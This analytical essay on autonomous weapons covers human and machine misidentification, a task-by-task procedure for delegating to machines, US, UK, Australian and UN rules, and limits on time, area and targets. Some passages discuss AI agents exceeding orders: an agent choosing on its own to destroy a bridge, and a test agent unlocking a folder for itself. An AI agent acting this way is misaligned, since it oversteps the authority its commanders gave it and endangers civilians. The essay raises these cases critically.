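Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* reviews research on how noise, heat, time pressure, lack of sleep, pressure to perform and stress affect soldiers. Tank gunners identify targets less accurately when they have to listen to their commander while aiming. They also expect to meet the enemy, so they are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. People holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine with no instinct to protect itself could wait under fire and collect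 more information.

A pilot over the convoy road could easily make the gunner's mistake, because after two hours of destroying army trucks, she would expect the next truck to belong to the army too.

Heller's argument is weaker on changed context than on recognition. He says that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they carry out rules that people set before activation. If so, nobody reconsiders at 08:20 whether the rules still make sense. He also expects accurate weapons to cause less civilian harm, but accuracy doesn't protect a family inside the targeted truck. Heller has a fair reply, which is that ordinary weapons have the same problem. A cruise missile may fly for fifteen minutes after launch, and civilians can arrive at the target in that time.

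David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has moved closer to Heller's position. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones that concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* (2026), he writes that recent advances in AI have changed his mind.

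Omand lists the questions an officer must ask before an attack, including whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians may die and whether the attack can wait. He regards these as trade-offs that a trained system could make using weights set by commanders. The system could log the weights so that others could check and improve them. This is hard to do with a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire. Omand expects fewer errors as a result. He doesn't claim that such machines would be moral agents, and he thinks the ethical problems are easier at sea than in a crowded city.

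A simplified version of such a rule would allow an attack only if

*p* × *M* > *w* × *H*

where *p* is the probability that the attack would serve its military purpose, *M* is the value of destroying the target, *H* is the expected number of civilians harmed, and *w* is the weight the commander gives to each of them. Suppose *M* is 10 and *w* is 20. At 06:30 the system estimates *p* at 0.93 and *H* at 0.05, so the rule compares 9.3 with 1 and permits the attack. With a family of four in the truck at 08:20, the true values are about 0 for *p* and 4 for *H*, and the rule would forbid the attack by a wide margin.

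But a system that hasn't detected the family still uses 0.93 and 0.05. The commander would have to raise *w* above 186 to stop the attack, which would also have stopped every justified attack earlier in the morning. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Omand has a way to supply the judgement in advance, but the system still needs the right predictions. Omand says the weights must adapt to context for a system to respond properly when circumstances change, but the system can't adapt them to a context it hasn't detected. He also reports no trial to support his forecast of fewer errors.

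In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical. But he assumes responsible design, suitable control measures and experienced operators who know the law well, so people would still have to notice many of the changes in circumstances.

### Whether people notice more

People miss a great deal. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Soldiers also misidentify each other. Fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side, accounted for 17% of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. In the 1991 Gulf War, according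 to Trabucco and Heller, it accounted for 24% of American casualties and 27 of the 35 US armoured vehicles destroyed.

In one of CNA's Afghan cases, which is close to the convoy example, some people noticed that children were present, but others failed to pass the information on or act on it. In February 2010, a helicopter crew in Uruzgan fired on vehicles carrying women and children, believing it was preventing an attack. A US drone crew had followed the vehicles for hours. According to the US military's investigation, analysts watching the drone's video from Florida had reported seeing children, but the drone crew played this down, and the ground commander never got an accurate picture.

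In the best-known case of people misreading correct data, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

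The Navy's investigators concluded that stress had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously, because they already expected an attack. This is called *scenario fulfilment*, in which people form an expectation and then disregard information that doesn't fit it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose views Trabucco and Heller summarise, argues that one advantage of machines is that they don't have this bias.

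A machine with a simple rule against attacking climbing aircraft that send civilian signals would probably have spared Flight 655. It is less clear that people in general would have failed, since the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. Later analysts have partly blamed the software, which had given the airliner's original track number to another aircraft that was descending. When the captain of the Vincennes asked about the old number, he may have received information about that other aircraft.

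The Vincennes case casts doubt on the idea that decisions at sea are simple. Ramos lists the open ocean and structured airspace among the places where autonomy may work. Omand uses a warship facing a drone swarm, perhaps in the Strait of Hormuz, as an example of a fight too fast for people. The Vincennes was in that area, under a civilian air route.

More recent cases don't settle the comparison either. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites press reports of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed 168 people. According to the Washington Post, the school was on a US target list, and a preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. It isn't clear whether software proposed the school, and a former official thought it had probably been on such lists for years. Gupta argues that the people who approved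 the target failed to catch outdated information.

Some machine errors have nothing to do with context. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by Russian drones that were beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. A better flight computer might have prevented the deaths, so the case offers little evidence about whether people notice changed circumstances better than machines do.

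**None of these figures is an error rate.** CNA's "about half" is the share of civilian casualties that came from misidentification, so it doesn't show how often soldiers who meet civilians misidentify them. Casualty records also tend to leave out the times when a soldier noticed something odd and held fire. Suppose soldiers meet civilians in 1,000 unclear situations, hold fire in 980 and shoot by mistake in 20. The records will contain the 20 errors but few of the 980 good decisions. A machine that shot by mistake in 3% of the same situations would make 30 errors, 10 more than the soldiers.

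Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has made a systematic comparison. They propose one in six steps, to be repeated for each legal principle:

1. List the mental tasks that a soldier or machine must perform to obey the principle.
2. Measure how well machines perform them now.
3. Estimate how machines will improve.
4. Measure how well soldiers perform them now.
5. Find out whether soldiers can improve.
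6. Work out in which situations machines would do better, and in which soldiers would.

One of the researchers' examples is a civilian truck parked near enemy forces. An attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. All four tasks concern a single moment. To cover changed context, the researchers would have to add a fifth task, realising that an answer which was right two hours ago is now wrong. They suspect that machines will eventually outperform soldiers in at least some situations. That seems plausible for recognition, but they have less reason to be confident about the fifth task.

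Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had more than 200 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same scenario to several OpenAI models. Many of the models' choices matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive. Describing the players as strict pacifists made little difference to the models' choices. The study covered decisions in a crisis rather than decisions about individual targets, and the models are now well out of date. The game also had no correct answers, so the results show where people and models differed, but not whose decisions were better.

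*Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, criticises the debate on human control as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". That is a fair description of the debate about whether people or machines notice more changes. The evidence shows that people often miss changes and that machines miss them for different reasons, but it doesn't show who misses more. The best argument for people is that they can use clues nobody listed beforehand, while the best argument for machines is that fear and fatigue don't affect them.

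### Whether people can learn to notice

The most encouraging evidence comes from Afghanistan. From 2009, planners in the NATO-led force there considered the risk to civilians earlier when planning operations, and analysts used reconnaissance to establish the "pattern of life", a baseline of normal civilian activity in an area. A soldier who knows that girls cut grass in a certain field every morning is less likely to mistake their sickles for weapons. CNA found that these efforts reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions.

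CNA attributes the improvement to the force moving important work to an earlier stage, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. The improvement therefore shows that an army can organise itself to make fewer mistakes, not necessarily that individual soldiers became more observant. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, draws a similar lesson for autonomous weapons. He wants US policy to define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, rather than concentrate on what an operator can do after activation.

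A baseline can also mislead analysts. Civilians on a given road may not normally travel in army trucks, so an analyst who relied on the pattern of life might mistake a family fleeing in one for soldiers.

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy funded TADMUS, a research programme on decision-making under stress. One of its courses taught officers to look for evidence that conflicted with their assessment of a contact and to consider how that assessment could be wrong. In simulations, officers who had taken the course identified more conflicting evidence than officers who hadn't. The crew of the Vincennes needed this skill, but a simulation can't reproduce the fear of a real attack.

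Machines can improve with practice too. In the computer-task experiments by Singh and colleagues, training on deliberately altered tasks helped a small model much more than ordinary training did. CNA also suggests using machine learning to improve pattern-of-life analysis. Evidence that people can learn to notice changed circumstances is a good reason to train them, but it doesn't establish that they will remain better at it than machines.

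### Whether people should decide even if they notice less

Some critics would keep the decision with people even if machines made fewer mistakes. One was Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of killing and wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time. Heller, who quotes him, replies that a human being has already decided by choosing the kinds of people and objects the machine will attack.

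*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies to Heller that a machine takes over a role people had understood to rest on human judgement, and that this change matters morally whether or not the machine "decides" as a person would. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that colonial wars and genocides have often involved the systematic application of violence, and argues for limits on how systematic collective violence should become.

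Trabucco and Heller object that if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths over fewer simply because humans were doing the killing. The objection is powerful, and anyone who would still want people to decide should say how many additional deaths they would accept. It is easier to insist on a human decision if machines would save one civilian in a hundred than if they would save fifty. But the objection depends on machines performing better, and nobody has shown that they do when circumstances have changed.

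Evidence can still show whether the person in charge really decides anything. Gupta cites an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. The Cipher Brief warns that human approval can become a formality when there are more targets than any operator can review. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is not deciding afresh in Heyns's sense. An army that accepts his principle would have to limit how many targets it sends each officer, even if it then attacks fewer.

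## Deciding which tasks a machine may perform alone

Nobody has shown that either people or machines are generally better at noticing changed circumstances, so a commander has to decide what to delegate one task at a time. For each task, she asks what could change while it is under way and who or what could notice the change. The procedure below puts those questions in order. An officer can use it before an operation, and an investigator can use it later to find where the officer's reasoning went wrong.

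1. Split the mission into tasks. "Stop the enemy using the road" contains several, including watching the road, choosing which vehicles to attack, attacking them and deciding when to stop. A machine may be good enough for one of these and unfit for another.
2. Write down the assumptions behind each task. Watching the road assumes little more than a working camera. Attacking vehicles assumes everything that the commander's staff checked at 06:00.
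3. Ask whether the system could sense that an assumption had failed. A proper answer names the sensor or message that would carry the news and what the system would do on receiving it.
4. Ask how fast the assumption could fail, compared with the time between the last check and the act. A depot might take weeks to become a clinic, but a truck can change hands in a minute.
5. Ask whether anyone can undo the act. A supply vehicle on the wrong road can turn round, while an explosion is permanent.
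6. Ask how grave an error would be. Some acts are easy to undo and still dangerous. An operator can switch off a radio jammer at once, but an ambulance crew may have needed the channel in the meantime.
7. Ask what a person would add in the time available. She adds something only if she has information or understanding that the machine lacks, time to use it and the power to stop the act.

The commander can then let the machine work alone, let it work while a person watches and can intervene, require a person's approval for each act, or keep the machine out of the task.

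A machine can work alone if it can sense the important failures in time to respond, or if its errors are minor and easy to undo. Human supervision suits tasks in which trouble develops slowly enough for someone to step in. Human approval suits grave and permanent acts where a person could detect a failed assumption that the machine would miss. If a person couldn't detect it from a screen either, the commander should send people to do the task or leave it undone. Self-defence is the main exception, because holding fire may kill more people than an error would.

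The same machine can often work in more than one of these ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the head of its maker, Anduril, an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

Supervision also requires an army to provide a supervisor. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, interviewed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample out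 of more than 300. But a commander who receives one of those three systems might choose supervision and find that nobody has arranged for it.

### Eight tasks

The answers in the table assume ordinary sensors and a radio link that sometimes fails. A commander with better equipment might choose differently.

| Task | Assumption most likely to fail | Could the system sense the failure? | If the system acts wrongly | What a person adds | Choice |
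|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving supplies along a closed military road | The depot is still in friendly hands | A roadblock, yes; the loss of the depot, only by radio | It can usually turn back | News from the front, often with hours to send it | Machine alone |
| Checking a target list for outdated entries | The newer data are correct | Rarely | A false alarm costs an analyst some time | A check of each flagged entry | Machine alone to flag entries, human approval to change the list |
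| Clearing mines from a marked lane | Nobody is near the mine | Partly: someone in a ditch may be out of view | The explosion may kill | A look around, with plenty of time | Machine alone to search, human approval to detonate |
| Carrying a wounded soldier to an aid post | He can survive the journey and the post is open | A falling pulse, yes; a closed post, only by radio | He may die on the way | A medic can change the treatment or the destination | Machine under supervision |
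| Defending a ship against missiles at close range | The object is a missile | Mostly, from its speed and path | It may kill hundreds | Very little in a few seconds | Machine under supervision |
| Attacking a radar | No civilians are nearby and the war is still on | No: the radar's signal is the same either way | It may kill bystanders | Recent images and news of a ceasefire | Human approval |
| Attacking vehicles on a road | Enemy soldiers are still using them | Rarely | It may kill a family | Reports from people near the road | Human approval |
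| Clearing a building | The people inside are fighters | Poorly | It may kill residents or soldiers who are surrendering | Soldiers on the spot can call out, wait and accept a surrender | No machine for the shooting, though a robot may look first |

The row on radars is stricter than existing practice. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Letting such a weapon work alone is easier to justify over an empty desert during a major battle than beside a town while the two sides are negotiating. Fighting inside buildings is the kind of close combat in which Ramos expects AI to fail.

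Checking target lists is probably the most useful task to give a machine now. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, several targeting experts hoped that more AI could help fix targeting errors, for example by automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab for review, if a public map showed it. The task requires no judgement about whether to attack, because the machine only flags entries for an analyst to review. Any error it misses stays on the list, so staff must not treat an unflagged target as verified.

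### The ship and the road

Defending a ship at close range is a difficult case because an error could kill hundreds of people, yet the officer may have five seconds. Waiting for her approval is worthwhile if

*q* × *c* × *H* > *D*

where *q* is the probability that an assumption has failed, *c* is the chance that she would notice in time, *H* is the harm from acting wrongly and *D* is the harm that the delay itself causes.

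In an invented example, one in 1,000 of the objects that the ship's gun would attack is an airliner with 300 people on board, and an officer with five seconds would notice one such error in 20. Requiring her approval would save 0.001 × 0.05 × 300 = 0.015 lives per attack on average. But if the delay makes a real missile ten percentage points more likely to hit the ship, and a hit kills 20 sailors, waiting would kill about two sailors per attack on average, so the gun should fire without her approval.

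The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes, enough time for an officer to question the data and ask a neighbouring ship's crew what they see. This makes *c* much higher, and a short delay does little harm while the aircraft is far away, so under the same formula human approval is the better choice. "Defending a ship" therefore covers two tasks, and a captain who hasn't separated them may apply the rule for missiles at close range to an aircraft that is still minutes away. At close range, the supervisor is most useful before any shooting starts. She decides when to switch the gun on, and she can switch it off when an airliner is due to pass.

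On the convoy road, a delay does less harm and circumstances are more likely to have changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that villagers have taken a truck, that an approver would notice this half the time, and that each such truck carries four people. Requiring approval then saves an average of 0.2 lives per attack. If the delay lets one truck in 20 escape, approval is worth requiring unless each escaped truck would lead to more than four deaths on the commander's own side.

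That calculation depends heavily on the approver noticing a problem half the time. If she sees only the aircraft's camera image, she can hardly do better than the software, and requiring her approval would save almost nobody, however careful she was. She needs a separate source, such as a scout near the road or an intercepted radio message, and few enough requests that she has time to use it.

The enemy may also jam the radio, which cuts the aircraft off from both the person who approves its attacks and any news that the trucks have changed hands. If this happens on a road with villages nearby, the aircraft should stop attacking. Some designers are instead working on aircraft that would continue. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly select and attack targets where jamming prevents radio control.

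A case in Libya somewhat resembles the convoy. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against supply convoys and retreating forces, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this and says that a person carries out its precision strikes. Retreating forces are a particularly bad target for a weapon without a link, because they may abandon vehicles or surrender at any time.

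### The rules a commander works under

A commander also has to follow her own government's rules. Applying different governments' rules to the aircraft over the convoy road shows that they differ more in wording than in what they clearly forbid.

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the UN said the phrase was deliberately flexible. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

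"Any army truck on this road" is probably too broad to count as a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, so the convoy aircraft would be fully autonomous rather than semi-autonomous and would have to pass the directive's reviews for such weapons. The directive doesn't require an operator to approve each truck. In practice, the United States may be stricter than the directive. According to Just Security, which knows of no reports to the contrary, a natural reading is that the US military doesn't currently authorise offensive weapons of this kind, but the Pentagon hasn't said so directly.

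Changed circumstances can also make it unclear which category a task belongs to. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The officer approved an attack on the tanks as a group, so a swarm that searches for them one by one is choosing some of the targets itself. A commander could avoid this doubt by requiring in the order that the swarm get new approval if the formation breaks up.

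Much of the public comparison with other countries comes from an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which sets rules for military AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through whatever human involvement suits the context. "Oversight" suggests that somebody keeps watching after launch, so under the most natural reading of the British rules, the aircraft could attack under supervision but probably not unwatched. But a British commander could argue that careful planning and a short mission were oversight enough. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, which would not settle whether the aircraft may attack unwatched either.

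Australia's policy of March 2026 requires that military AI be lawful, follow a set of values and have controls proportionate to the risk. It also commits the armed forces to reviewing the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The policy gives a commander no test for a particular attack, so if the convoy aircraft had passed its legal review, she would still have to work out for herself how to judge the attack.

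An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's system, with a confidence score of 0.94. She has 90 seconds to decide, and her legal officer has 30 of them. She has to ask him whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The article argues that in practice Australians follow the standard the ally built into the tool.

The article drafts five procedures that units could try:

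- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and where its data came from, and the commander acknowledges each of these before authorising the attack.
- Staff flag targets that rest on doubtful data, for example because the model has recently had an update. The flag doesn't stop an attack, but it changes what they must record.
- A second officer must agree to an attack above a set level of risk to civilians.
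- The legal officer asks five fixed questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- Staff keep a record of each attack for later review.

These steps would make it harder to approve a target without thinking. They would do less to protect the family in the truck, because a commander could complete every one of them using information from 06:00. The second officer might be reading the same old report as the first. The most promising item is the legal officer's last question, about what the commander would want to know if she had ten more seconds. It would be more direct to ask when someone last confirmed the facts and what could have changed since.

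The Cove also recommends that Australia repeat its legal review of decision-support software when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. Commanders should likewise reconsider which tasks the software may perform alone after such a change. If a commander let version 4 check target lists alone because it had done well in trials, she has much less evidence about version 5.

### The Red Cross and the UN draft

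The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, Anews reports. The bans might not cover the convoy aircraft, because it targets trucks, even though there are people in them, and its behaviour is easy to predict. But nobody at 06:00 can predict who will be in the trucks by 08:20. The ban on unpredictable weapons might therefore cover this mission if "unpredictable" refers to the consequences of using a weapon, but if it refers only to the machine's behaviour, the restrictions would determine whether the mission is allowed.

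Until early September 2026, the UN draft gave a clearer answer. It required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a summary of a Washington Post report. Someone would have had to check each truck. Read literally, though, the requirement might also have stopped a ship's gun from firing at a missile until a person had checked the target, which would be a bad rule when the crew has only seconds to stop the missile.

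The American and Russian delegations had this requirement removed on the last day of talks, along with a provision on ethics and wording that systems must work "predictably" and "reliably". Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a fuller Ukrainian summary, attributes the account to three people familiar with the closed session, which lasted about 15 hours. The two delegations reportedly brought about ten lawyers each, twice as many as other delegations, and proposed changes faster than small delegations could respond. Without the requirement, the draft would no longer oblige anyone to look at each truck, although its more general language on human judgement would still be open to argument.

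The American objection to a fixed standard has some merit. The Lieber Institute article *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. In the American view, the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. The article gives the example of a system that defends against drones, which may need less human input during a fight than a weapon loitering over a city. The task table gives similar results. But a negotiator could meet most of the objection by requiring verification for attacks and exempting close-range defence against missiles and drones. Removing the requirement altogether goes much further than the argument supports.

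At their November 2026 conference, CCW members agreed to a two-year process in which the expert group will also recommend whether the new instrument should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to start negotiating one immediately, as 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before. Until the work is finished, commanders will have to rely on existing humanitarian law and their own countries' policies.

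### New American guidance

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official account of how US forces choose what to attack. It isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

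For the convoy, this would mean moving from human approval to supervision, with the aircraft attacking unless somebody stopped it. A distracted officer or a broken radio link would then allow an attack rather than prevent one. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes the present, so it doesn't contradict what the doctrine expects in the future.

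On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI for national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum lists qualities that military AI must have and defines them:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
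- Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them.

Reliability, on this definition, is almost the same as task competence. The convoy aircraft is reliable, and it is arguably more robust the better it destroys trucks in conditions nobody planned for. It is also steerable, since it pursues the objective it was given. Only controllability would help the family, and only if someone were monitoring the aircraft. An update of the directive that demanded reliability, robustness and steerability but neglected controllability could produce weapons that carry out orders very well even after those orders have become wrong.

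Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the risks of rapidly rewriting the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement. According to his summary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the existing directive requires weapons to work as intended, operate within a geographical area, allow someone to terminate their use and resist enemy manipulation. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, which matters for delegation because those staff would probably know who lives near the road.

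The update was due on 3 September, but the Pentagon was still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, another summary of the Washington Post's reporting. No public update seems to have appeared by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what the new version changes. The Pentagon might have finished it quietly, as it did with the April doctrine, which the press first reported in June. Until a new version is known to be in force, it makes sense to plan by the 2023 text.

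### Systems that interpret an order

The procedure assumes that a person splits the mission into tasks. Newer AI systems, called *agents*, can also do this. Scale AI, an American company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". If a commander tells such a system to keep the enemy off the road until 10:00, it might send one drone to watch, mark some trucks for attack and schedule a second drone to destroy them. It might instead plan to destroy a bridge if it calculates that this would be quicker.

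When a commander approves only an aim, the agent chooses the tasks and the assumptions behind them. If it chooses to destroy a bridge, that choice depends on the assumptions that no ambulance needs the bridge and that the commander's own side won't want to cross it next week. She never considered those assumptions because she never thought of the bridge. Software that only carries out a list of tasks can't cause this problem.

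It is unclear how existing rules apply to these agents. Just Security points out that they don't fit the Pentagon's categories, which concern weapon systems. Each drone in the example might count as semi-autonomous if an operator had selected its targets, but the operator may only have accepted a plan that an agent wrote. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. That would close the loophole, but reviewers would have to test a network whose parts change frequently.

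Armies already let people interpret orders. A captain who learns that the enemy has left the road is supposed to think about why her colonel wanted it closed, and perhaps call off the attack. Unlike the convoy aircraft, an agent might also work out from the report of the retreat that the trucks no longer mattered. But the colonel has usually trained with the captain and knows how she thinks, and the captain can refuse an order. Commanders have much less experience of how an agent will read an unusual order. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, an agent that unlocked a folder for itself counted as a success, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a military network.

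A sensible rule for attacks is that an agent may do less than the order allows, but never more. It may hold fire when something looks wrong. Before it attacks a new kind of target or uses a new method, it must show an officer the proposed task and the assumptions behind it, and the officer must go through the procedure again. However, an enemy could learn which signs make the agent hold fire. The rule also works badly for defence, where a system that held fire might let a missile through. And an agent can list only the assumptions it has identified, so the officer still has to look for others.

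### Whether a checklist can make the choice

One could object to any procedure like this that choosing what to delegate is itself a matter of judgement, which no checklist can replace. This is largely correct. The answers depend on how the commander divides the mission, as the ship example showed, and the procedure includes no rule for dividing it. Her list of assumptions will be incomplete. Two officers could also agree on every fact and still disagree about how many escaped trucks would justify a risk to one family.

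An article in The Cove recommends that Australian doctrine adopt a grid of five targeting phases, three decision speeds and three roles for AI, with a procedural standard for each of the 45 combinations. It doesn't propose any of the standards. Writing them would take the same judgement that officers now exercise case by case, but they could exercise it in advance, with lawyers present and more time to think.

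Rules need not leave the matter to each commander's sense of what is appropriate. The Lieber Institute's scholars explain the American case for flexibility, but warn that without stronger safeguards the standard could become a formality. They suggest minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. A written procedure also helps if it makes commanders record what they expect. If a commander has recorded that she expected civilians to stay off the road until 10:00, her deputy can challenge this at 06:00 and an investigator can check it the next day. If she has recorded only that the level of human judgement was appropriate, they have little to challenge or check.

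The choice to delegate also depends on assumptions that can stop being true. At 06:00, when the road is full of soldiers and few civilians are nearby, a commander might reasonably let the aircraft attack under supervision without asking her to approve each attack. By 08:05, when she hears that the brigade has retreated, her choice is no longer a good one, even though the aircraft is working as well as before. When she delegates the task, she should write down what news would make her take it back and who must tell her.

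## Setting limits on time, area and targets

A list of events that should end a mission helps only if someone reports them, so operating limits are needed for when nobody does. The aircraft over the convoy road stops attacking at 10:00, even if its commander has heard nothing about the retreat. But the family died at 08:20, 100 minutes before that time limit. The aircraft stayed within all its limits, which were too loose for what could happen that morning.

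### What each limit guards against

A limit on duration guards against changes that take time, such as a retreat or a ceasefire, even if nobody knows what has changed. Boulanin and colleagues point out that results become harder to predict the longer a weapon operates by itself, because its surroundings keep changing.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as searches became longer or wider. A radio link would have let a person check its targets, but it would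 have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

When the target can move, a longer flight also means a larger area to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to where a ship had been and then searched everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. If the ship can travel at 30 knots and the missile takes half an hour to arrive, the ship may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its original position, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. If the missile takes an hour, the area is four times as large and may contain many more civilian ships.

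A limit on area makes it less likely that the aircraft will encounter people or objects the staff haven't considered. A 2 km stretch of road without houses is easier to check and watch than 10 km past three villages. However, the limit binds only the aircraft, so villagers can still drive into the area. Boulanin and colleagues therefore also recommend controlling the surroundings, for example with barriers, warnings or a declared exclusion zone, as armed forces already do around some minefields and air defences. The commander in the convoy example, though, can't put barriers on a road the enemy holds.

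An exclusion zone can also make people too confident about who is inside it. In 1994, US fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. According to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), one controller on a radar aircraft had let the helicopters into the zone, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots from the same aircraft didn't know. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

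A limit on target type is most useful when the targets can't easily change hands. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a mine from 1979, was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones, ignoring ships on the surface. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because no civilian vessels went that deep and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Army trucks are a much worse choice, because villagers might take them. The commander could narrow the profile to trucks towing artillery, which villagers are unlikely to take, but trucks carrying the enemy's ammunition would then get through. She could also add a no-strike list of places, such as the villages.

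Even a very narrow limit does not help if the information behind it is wrong from the start. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The weapon went where its operators had sent it, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps.

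A cap on the number of attacks limits how often a system can repeat an error. If a software rule is wrong about one truck full of villagers, it will be wrong about the next one too. Attacks also change the situation, since an army that has lost ten trucks is more likely to abandon the rest. With a cap of four attacks, the aircraft might have returned to base by 07:30, and the commander would have had to check the road again before sending another aircraft.

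A loose limit of one kind can be acceptable if the others are tight. The CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions, each able to pick out an armoured vehicle by itself. Using it permits many attacks at once, but they take place within moments over an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres, so there is little time for anything to change.

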